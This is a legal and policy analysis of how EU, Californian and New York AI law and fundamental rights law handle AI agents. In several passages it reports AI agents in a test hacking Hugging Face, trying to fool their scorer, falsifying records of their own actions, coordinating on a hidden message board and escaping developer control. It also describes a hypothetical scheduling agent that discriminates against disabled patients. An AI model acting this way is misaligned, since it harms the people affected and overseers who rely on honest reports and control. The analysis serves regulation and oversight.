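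So even if EU law reached an American company's internal test, the high-risk rules would not have covered the behaviour that led to the attack. More inspectors would not have helped, because they would have had nothing to inspect under these rules. This is good evidence that the paradigm matters, although legislators can change what the rules cover. They have already done so for high-risk systems tested on the public, and separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models begin before release.

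### Changes after sale

Product safety law has long treated a product that is altered enough after sale as a new product that needs a new assessment. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change takes over the provider's obligations.

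The first assessment is thus the baseline for judging later changes. CERRE imagines a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the software on last year's applications, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The retailer could also change who gets shortlisted without changing the code, by moving the cut-off on the vendor's settings page.

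Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent can change while it is running:

- **Anticipated adaptation** includes choosing tools from a documented list, looking up documents, and using information from earlier in a conversation. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour, it is part of the assessed product.
- **Continued learning** changes the system itself, for instance by updating the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) using data from customers. This may be a substantial modification unless the provider covered it in the initial assessment. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.
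- **Emergent drift** is change that nobody planned. An agent may combine its tools in a new way, gradually shift its behaviour as its memory grows, or find ways around human oversight.

Drift is the hardest of these to fit into product law. The Commission's guide to EU product rules lists three questions about a software update: did it change the product's original functions in a way the manufacturer had not anticipated, did it create a new hazard or increase the risk, and did someone then make the modified product available? These questions suit an update released on a specific date. They are hard to apply to an agent whose memory grows a little every day, because there is no particular day on which to ask them and nobody supplies the product again.

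A provider could also move a long way from the assessed product through a series of changes that are each too small to count as a substantial modification. An earlier draft of the Act, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined substantial modification as "a modification or a series of modifications", but the final text refers only to "a change". CERRE suggests that the Commission could address this by requiring a periodic check of whether minor updates have added up to a major one, though it warns of the extra work for companies.

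Nannini and colleagues therefore conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They reason that a provider must be able to show that its system meets the requirements. Once the agent's behaviour leaves the range covered by the assessment, the assessment no longer shows that the system complies. A provider that cannot tell whether its agent has left that range cannot show that it still meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.

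The conclusion does not yet describe the law in force. Nannini and colleagues called the essential requirements "already binding" in April 2026, but the high-risk rules were not due to apply until August, and legislators have since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. A provider can sell such an agent today without breaking these rules.

The argument is stronger as a prediction about December 2027, at least for an agent whose provider has little idea what the agent is doing. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and systems that are "as resilient as possible" to errors, without saying that a provider must trace every change. A provider might accept that it cannot follow the agent's reasoning, restrict the agent to a few harmless tools, and argue that the agent can never leave the assessed range. Some drift can also be traced. Nannini and colleagues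 themselves cite a study by Rath that measured drift in groups of agents, although the decline was not linear and current monitoring is not designed to detect it.

They also propose a way to make drift traceable. The provider would regularly save the agent's list of tools, its memory and the policies that govern it, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a set limit. This would give an authority records to inspect and stop providers from avoiding evidence of drift by not measuring it. Providers usually assess their own compliance, so one that never measures drift can sincerely go on declaring that its system complies, even if the law now prohibits the system and neither the provider nor the regulator knows.

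Medical device regulation offers a partial solution. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, and since 2022 American law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan normally requires a new application.

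Article 43(4) similarly lets a provider settle some changes in advance. The main difference is that the FDA can reject a plan as too vague, whereas the provider of a recruitment system in the EU usually writes and approves its own list of changes. As CERRE points out, providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a broad definition postpones the next one. The difference from the FDA's approach is smaller for AI medical devices in the EU that need a notified body's assessment. Neither approach solves emergent drift, because a plan can include only changes that someone has thought of.

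### Chains of systems and tools

An assessment of one product may also miss harm that arises from how products interact. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. Each system has passed its own conformity assessment. The first estimates a patient's surgical risk. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set how readily an alarm sounds after the operation. The fourth allocates beds based partly on the third system's predictions.

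The first vendor then updates its system with more recent data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan set out in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the third system's alarms were tuned to the old scores. If a patient who used to count as high-risk now counts as low-risk, the alarm will sound later, and the patient may be less safe even though nobody has changed the third system.

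The vendors must monitor their own products after sale, and providers must report serious incidents once they establish a causal link to their system. In a chain like this one, establishing that link may require logs from four companies and the hospital. The Act can deal with a harmful combination if someone recognises it, but it does not clearly make anyone responsible for assessing the combination before a patient is harmed.

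Agents make such chains more common, because a single general-purpose agent can take on many tasks that would otherwise need separate products. It therefore matters whether the agent is classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are fairly strict on this. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose will include those uses and the system will be high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service excluding those uses is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

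The guidelines are still a draft. The compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, but none had appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Market surveillance authorities are still likely to use it as their starting point.

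If the Commission keeps this approach, companies that sell an agent as suitable for any task will find it much harder to avoid the high-risk rules. They can still avoid them by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials. A customer that then turns the agent into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original company may not have to help it comply.

This works when the customer makes a deliberate choice, but less well when employees in a personnel department start using a general assistant to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. CERRE's most difficult case is an agent that enters a high-risk area on its own while pursuing a broader objective. For example, a manager might ask an agent to cut a department's costs, and the agent might begin ranking employees for dismissal. The manager never chose to use it for personnel decisions, and the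 provider may have excluded that use. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

The companies that make an agent's tools are even harder to regulate under the Act. An agent may depend on someone else's search engine, payment service or database connector, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the makers of such tools are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. Their one relevant duty is in Article 25(4), which requires suppliers of tools and components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access needed for compliance. This duty suits agents less well than factories that buy parts from regular suppliers, because an agent may find a new service online and start using it the same afternoon, without its provider ever having heard of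 the company. The duty also does not apply to most free and open-source tools, or when the agent is not high-risk.

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the preliminary view that the Act's existing definitions cover agents and that its existing rules therefore apply to them.

This convincingly answers the claim that agents fall outside the Act. A separate legal category for agents would also have drawbacks, because companies would argue about whether their products belonged in it, and the definition could soon be out of date. But most of the Act's demanding requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems, and those requirements must also fit the way agents cause harm. *Regulating AI Agents* accepts that the Act applies to agents in principle but criticizes the fit between its requirements and the harms agents cause.

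### Classifying the clinic's agent

The rules for the clinic's scheduling agent depend heavily on how it is classified. The medical device route probably does not apply, because software that only arranges appointments has no medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The remaining route is Annex III, where the relevant area is access to essential services. That area covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to assess people's eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare. It also covers systems for triaging emergency patients.

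A private clinic's scheduler fits neither description, because it handles no emergencies and its stated purpose is to decide when patients come, not whether they are entitled to care. The case is closer for a clinic that works for a public health service, since its patients could argue that someone who never gets an appointment has in effect lost access to healthcare. But under the Act, a system's purpose is the one given in the supplier's documents, and no supplier would advertise a product that turns disabled people away. If an authority nevertheless placed the scheduler in Annex III, the supplier could not claim that it posed no significant risk, because predicting from personal records whether a patient will attend is a form of profiling, and Annex III systems that profile people are always high-risk.

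The agent is therefore most likely not high-risk, especially in a private clinic. This has considerable consequences for the three risks.

| | If the agent is not high-risk | If it is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **It avoids patients who miss appointments** | The supplier has no duty under the Act to look for this behaviour | The supplier must look for such risks and reduce them before sale |
| **An update opens patient records to it** | No new assessment | A new assessment, if the supplier had not planned the update and it affects compliance |
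| **It refuses the same patients week after week** | No duty under the Act to keep logs | Logs and monitoring, though someone still has to compare decisions across patients |

Some rules apply in either case. Since August 2026, AI systems that interact with people have generally had to disclose that they are AI. A patient would therefore know that a machine had told them Tuesday was full, but would not learn why. A market surveillance authority can also investigate any AI system that it has reason to think presents a risk, but it would check for compliance with the Act, which requires little of systems outside the high-risk class.

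General product safety law probably does not fill the gap. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products, and Nannini and colleagues doubt that it extends to software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover such software, but it deals with cybersecurity, so a secure agent could comply fully even if it turned disabled patients away.

The outcome might have been different if the clinic had bought a general-purpose agent. Under the draft guidelines, an agent advertised for almost any office task would be high-risk unless its provider had consistently excluded the high-risk uses. The specialised scheduler avoids this classification because its supplier described it precisely, even though the two products could contain the same model, read the same records and refuse the same patients.

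## Safety rules for general-purpose models and their developers

Intended purpose is a poor guide to the risks of a general-purpose model, because its developer may have no particular purpose in mind. One model can write wedding speeches, sort CVs and search a bank's software for weaknesses. The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for such models. Legislators added them later in the negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Agents*.

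These rules regulate the model itself, regardless of how customers use it. The main safety duties, in Article 55, apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies that build on a model. A model normally falls into this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate other models, and says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

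California and New York moved further from product law by regulating the developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a "frontier model" using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

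Both state laws cover catastrophic risk from developing, storing or using a model, as well as from releasing it. A company can therefore have duties before it has anything to sell, and it cannot avoid them just by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

### Binding duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

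Signing the code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that adhering to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, about two weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems.

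The American statutes are binding, but much of what they enforce is a document the developer writes. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and manages the internal use of its models. Neither statute sets a level of risk at which development must stop, so a company with a vague framework faces less legal risk than one that fails to follow a demanding framework.

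The penalties are modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York also prohibits large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not safety.

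### How the Code of Practice works

A company that signs the Code has to identify systemic risks in two ways. First, it draws up an open-ended list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and keeps those that meet the definition of systemic risk. Second, it must always assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

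Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that SB 53 and a bill in the US Senate also address it. Having a separate category for loss of control lets an authority name the problem directly instead of treating it as a lack of accuracy or robustness.

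The Code also lists tendencies that might cause systemic risks, including disregard for legal duties, harmful resistance to having goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems. This list describes fairly well what OpenAI's agents did a year later. After the open-ended search, a provider can decide that a danger is not systemic and take it no further, but it cannot do so with loss of control.

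The provider must then test the model in conditions that match its expected use. If it plans to sell the model with a web browser and a team of other agents, it must evaluate the model with equivalent tools and software. This partly addresses the problem Srinivasan and colleagues found with testing a model alone, but the duty covers only uses the provider plans or considers, or knows of from similar models. The provider must also try to prevent the model from hiding its abilities during the tests.

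Next, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they are. For each of the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. For loss of control, for example, a provider might set a lower tier for models that can evade simple monitoring and a higher tier for models that can evade the best available monitoring. If the model has reached only the lower tier, the provider needs the safeguards it set out for that tier, plus a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model's capabilities.

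As under Article 9 of the product rules, the provider judges its own risks, but here the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the reasoning without having to ask for it. The provider must normally submit a report that includes test results and random samples of the model's answers by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the provider releases the model.

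After release, the provider must monitor the model, for example through user feedback, incident forms and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. It must update its report if the model's capabilities, tools or uses change enough to undermine the report's reasoning. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

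### What counts as a reportable incident

The AI Act, SB 53 and RAISE all require developers to report certain incidents, but they define those incidents largely by the harm that results.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm that makes an incident reportable** | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophe | Same as California |
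| **Reportable without such harm** | Nothing in the Act; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Same as California |
| **Unreleased models** | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| **Deadline** | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency |

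The state laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

The EU definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) interprets "incident or malfunction" broadly, so that even "unexpected system behaviour" can qualify. The definition is restricted mainly by the requirement that the incident or malfunction lead to a listed harm.

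The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, although the Act's list of harms in Article 3(49) does not mention them. But the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a company could argue that it must report a cyberattack only if the attack also causes one of the listed harms.

Companies may also hesitate to report because they fear the consequences. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an article by the law firm act legal, leaves open whether this principle will hold in practice.

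### Applying the definitions to the Hugging Face attack

Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the attack on Hugging Face. The EU definition does not require death or injury, but the other harms are hard to establish. It is debatable whether taking credentials, data and private code did serious harm to property. If the data included personal information about people in the EU, there might have been a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. HSF Kramer concluded in July that whether the attack met the definition would depend on consequences still under investigation.

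The models' legal status is also uncertain. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model repeats the exemption for research and development before release. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking, so it could argue that Article 55 did not apply. The Code supports a broader view, since signatories commit to tracking incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. But even this wording does not clearly cover a model that will never go on sale.

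OpenAI would find this argument harder to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the attack. HSF Kramer's summary contrasts Sol with a "more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol had already been released. If Sol was on the EU market, OpenAI had duties for it. The Code generally treats a version with fewer safeguards as the same model. On 20–21 July, OpenAI, which signed the Code in 2025, linked its agents to the attack. On the broader reading of the Code, its first report was due by about 26 July.

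SB 53 can apply to the main model even though it was unreleased, provided that its training passed the compute threshold. California's reporting form must even record whether an incident involved internal use. Harm is again the difficulty, because an incident without an injury or a catastrophe can qualify only as deception of the developer.

That category fits reasonably well. The agents were trying to fool OpenAI's scorer, and some experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, not deception. It is less clear whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacked a company without human direction, which is substantial evidence that it did. OpenAI could reply that the agents were pursuing a better test score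 and did limited damage. If the incident was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the deadline for reporting it was 4 August.

New York's law was not in force, but the original New York State Senate text shows how much the wording affects which incidents are covered. It covered cases where a model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested, and any critical failure of technical controls. Neither required an injury, although the event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack would have fitted this definition much more easily, and the forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May might have fitted it too. Legislators replaced this definition with California's narrower one before the law took effect.

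News coverage has not mentioned an SB 53 report on the attack. This is weak evidence that OpenAI did not file one, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. In Europe, confidentiality rules protect what providers send to the AI Office, so the lack of a public report there is also weak evidence that none was filed.

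The clearest official response is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. The state wants a court to order changes at the company (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general began investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable".

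The suit relies on a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details. No court has tested these allegations yet. If the number is right, most of those events may never have been reportable, because under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury or involves the kind of deception described above. The attorney general heard about them through an investigation that began after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

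SB 53 gives the authorities one way to learn of a danger before an incident occurs. It protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they tell the attorney general that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. This might have helped in May or June, but only if the staff who found the agents' message board had recognised how serious it was.

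### The three risks under the model rules

Goal-directed misbehaviour is much easier to recognise under these rules than under product safety law. The Code lists misalignment with human intent as a source of risk, and the American frameworks must cover models that circumvent oversight. Both apply before release. But the misbehaviour matters legally only if it could contribute to a very large-scale risk. If an AI agent sent the police a false tip, this would be a useful warning for its developer, but the developer probably would not have to report it as an incident.

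The Code also handles post-deployment change better than the product rules do. New tools and more computing power can trigger an update even if the intended purpose stays the same, and the six-month deadline can catch gradual change that has no obvious starting date. The main weakness is that the provider has to know about the change. If a customer connects the model to a new database on its own servers, the provider may never find out.

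SB 53 is less demanding. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but it defines what counts as substantial in its own framework. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. The summary can include only what the company has noticed. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board when they restarted the test in July, so they could hardly have reported it.

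The Code requires providers to consider interactions with other AI systems, and a report on a serious incident must describe the chain of events that led to it. These requirements could reveal a harmful sequence even if each step seemed harmless. The American definition of catastrophe is narrower because the deaths or damage must arise from a "single incident". It might cover a hundred agents that jointly shut down a hospital network, but it might not cover a million small decisions that together cost people more than $1 billion, since it is unclear what the single incident would be.

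### Objections to the thresholds

Training compute is a crude measure of danger. It does not reflect the tools a model can use or how long it can work on a problem, and a small model can acquire abilities by learning from a larger one's answers. The threshold can also cover too many models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules. These experts assumed that 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the rules, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

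The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate whether a model will cross it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Legislators can also revise the threshold, which matters because the same amount of computing produces more capable models every year. The Commission can change its threshold and designate models on other grounds, while California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. These provisions make a compute threshold tolerable as a first filter, provided that officials use them.

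A revenue threshold is harder to justify on safety grounds, because low revenue does not make a developer's model safer. A California State Assembly committee proposed a $100 million threshold for an earlier draft of SB 53 to avoid burdening smaller startups, and the final threshold is $500 million. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that it might then need further legislation.

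Smaller companies that pass the compute threshold must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about their models. But the civil penalties in both state laws apply only to large developers, so the smaller companies' duties are difficult to enforce. The EU has no revenue threshold for these rules, and the Code instead offers small companies simpler ways to comply.

Another objection is that serious harm often falls well short of catastrophe. The state laws' basic test sets thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, so an agent that seriously injured 50 people and caused $900 million in damage would not have caused a catastrophe. Supporters can reply that an office with few experts should concentrate on the worst dangers, and that other laws still apply to the rest. California's decision to sue under its general business law supports this reply,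 but it also means that authorities may not learn of a serious failure through the specialised safety law.

### The clinic's agent

The agent that turns disabled patients away falls outside these rules even if it runs on one of the world's most powerful models. Its supplier built a scheduling system on another company's model, so the supplier is not the model's provider under Article 55. The supplier is also not a frontier developer under SB 53 or RAISE, because it has not trained a frontier model.

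The company that trained the model has duties, and the Code mentions discrimination among the risks the company should consider. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. A much weaker program could also learn to avoid patients who miss appointments, and the loss of 40 kept appointments at one clinic does not affect that market significantly. The harm falls even further short of the American definition of catastrophe.

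The EU's duty to report serious incidents might still apply to the model's provider, because the list of harms includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The duty would apply only if the refusals breached such an obligation and the provider learned that its model had led to them.

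## Fundamental rights law

Fundamental rights law focuses on the person a decision affects. The main texts in Europe are the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU's institutions and its member states when they apply EU law. Neither normally binds a private clinic or a software company directly. Statutes such as anti-discrimination laws and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extend rights to dealings between private parties.

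### Interference and justification

A court usually works through a rights case in a fixed order. It first identifies who holds the right and whether the state, or another party with a duty, has interfered with it. The party that interfered must then show that the interference had a legal basis and a legitimate aim. Finally, the interference must be proportionate, which means that it can achieve its aim, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the burden on the person is not excessive compared with the benefit. Interference with a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, can never be justified.

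In 2020 a court in The Hague applied this reasoning to SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from different agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but it ruled against the government without needing proof that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. It found that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance between this aim and private life, because the state had disclosed too little about how SyRI worked for anyone to check it.

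Legislators apply the same test to their own rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI bans systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. In the preamble to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the European Union accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but justify it by its aim and its narrow limits, which exclude, for example, cartoonish images. Companies have rights too, so proportionality can also restrict what a regulator may demand of them.

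### What a "risk to fundamental rights" means

Unlike fundamental rights law, product safety law tolerates some remaining danger. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, a provider must reduce risks until the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) is acceptable.

Suppose a company's human recruiters reject 20 of every 1,000 applicants because of their ethnic origin, and new software cuts this to 5. The company has still discriminated against those 5 people, even if a risk manager could reasonably call the remaining risk acceptable. Each of them can sue, and the fairer treatment of the other 15 does not weaken their claims. EU law allows almost no justification for direct discrimination based on ethnic origin.

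The risk manager has a point, since the software is a real improvement and rights law gives the company little credit for it. But rights law gives the five applicants the power to demand a justification, which an entry in the company's risk file would not.

The AI Act combines the two approaches in the phrase "risk to fundamental rights". The phrase is awkward because a violation is a legal conclusion, and a justified interference is not a violation. Estimating the probability of a violation would partly mean predicting how a judge will weigh the reasons. It is more workable to estimate how likely and how serious an interference is, and then ask separately whether it can be justified. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) recommends something close to this in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the final step of its method, the assessor asks whether the interference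 is necessary and whether the risks are proportionate to the system's practical benefits, taking into account ways of reaching the same goal without AI.

### Assessments and automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards.

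The controller keeps the assessment. It must consult the data protection authority before processing the data only if it concludes that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. Otherwise, it doesn't have to send the assessment to anyone unless the authority asks for it.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, including health data.

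The obvious way around Article 22 is to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. One of FRA's interviewees, whose organisation had developed and was using a system for health-related classifications, said that if the official "just presses the button", it becomes in a sense an AI decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

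These rules may change. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, the Commission proposed letting companies automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that national governments appeared to have dropped the redesign of Article 22 from their draft. They were still revising that draft in May, when they received the Council of the European Union's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

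### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the duty applies only to systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. So if the AI in a surgical robot is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, even a public hospital does not have to assess it under Article 27.

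The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to those people. It must also describe the human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. The list does not require the deployer to justify interfering with people's rights. This is surprising for a fundamental rights assessment, especially since the GDPR's older assessment requires such a justification.

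| | Data protection impact assessment (GDPR) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must do it** | Controllers whose processing is likely to pose a high risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers |
| **Must it address proportionality?** | Yes | Not explicitly |
| **Who receives it** | Nobody by default; the authority if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority |
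| **When to revise it** | At least when the risk changes | When the deployer considers that something on the list has changed |
| **In force** | Since 2018 | From December 2027 |

Deployers may refer to parts of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them in the Article 27 assessment, so a careful data protection assessment can fill the gap. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), ECNL, a legal centre for civil society groups, welcomes the decision to keep the two assessments separate. Some industry groups wanted to abolish the Article 27 assessment, but ECNL objects that data protection assessments are unpublished and in practice do not cover fundamental rights comprehensively. Public authorities will have to enter a summary of their Article 27 findings in a public EU database, except in areas such as law enforcement and migration.

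Article 77 of the AI Act gives bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to the documents that companies keep under the Act. The original text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* prints alongside the new wording, let these bodies request documents about Annex III systems directly, and they only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the July 2026 amendment, they have had to go through that authority, which obtains the documents from the company if necessary, but their requests are no longer limited to Annex III systems. If the documents are not enough to determine whether a violation occurred, the rights body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system.

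An intermediary may slow investigations, although it must respond without undue delay. The rights bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. Timing is the larger problem for now, because Article 77 has applied since August 2026 but the high-risk rules that will produce most of the useful documents start to apply only in December 2027.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

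The Council of Europe, which drafted the European Convention on Human Rights, has also produced a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU signed it in September 2024. Article 16 of the treaty requires states to have measures for repeatedly assessing and reducing risks to human rights throughout an AI system's life.

Like the AI Act, the treaty exempts research and development, but its exemption does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights. The treaty's wording could therefore cover an experiment like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its practical effect is limited because it binds only states that ratify it, leaves them considerable choice over how to deal with private companies, and gives individuals no new court. The assessment method that the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted in November 2024 is not binding.

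### How organisations assess rights in practice

FRA's December 2025 study is useful evidence of what providers and deployers do before the AI Act requires them to assess fundamental rights. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers conducted 38 interviews: 11 with providers, 10 with deployers, 5 with organisations that were both, and 12 with experts. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eighteen members of the public also gave their views in interviews or small groups.

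None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance and risks to the business. They were more aware of discrimination than the people FRA had interviewed for a similar report in 2020, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments. One employer measured its system's bias by gender and age but introduced no new processes or policies afterwards. A provider said that internal guidelines were not worth developing because its customers had shown too little interest in rights.

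Interviewees also overlooked the rights closest to their own work. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. When FRA asked about safeguards, many relied on human oversight, even though the people overseeing a system may trust its output too much.

The sample is small, and FRA does not present it as representative. The researchers also had trouble finding organisations willing to talk, so those that had done the least may be missing. The findings suggest that an authority receiving the first assessments will find a good deal about privacy and bias and much less about anything else. They do not show that companies will ignore Article 27, since neither the duty nor the official template was in place at the time.

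### Data breaches caused by an AI agent

Rights law seldom depends on the intentions of the person or system that caused the interference, so it can handle goal-directed misbehaviour more easily than rules on accuracy or robustness can. The GDPR, for example, defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads, even accidentally, to a result such as unauthorised access. HSF Kramer concludes that an intrusion by an AI agent counts in the same way as one by a human hacker. The controller must notify the data protection authority, if feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It can supply missing details later.

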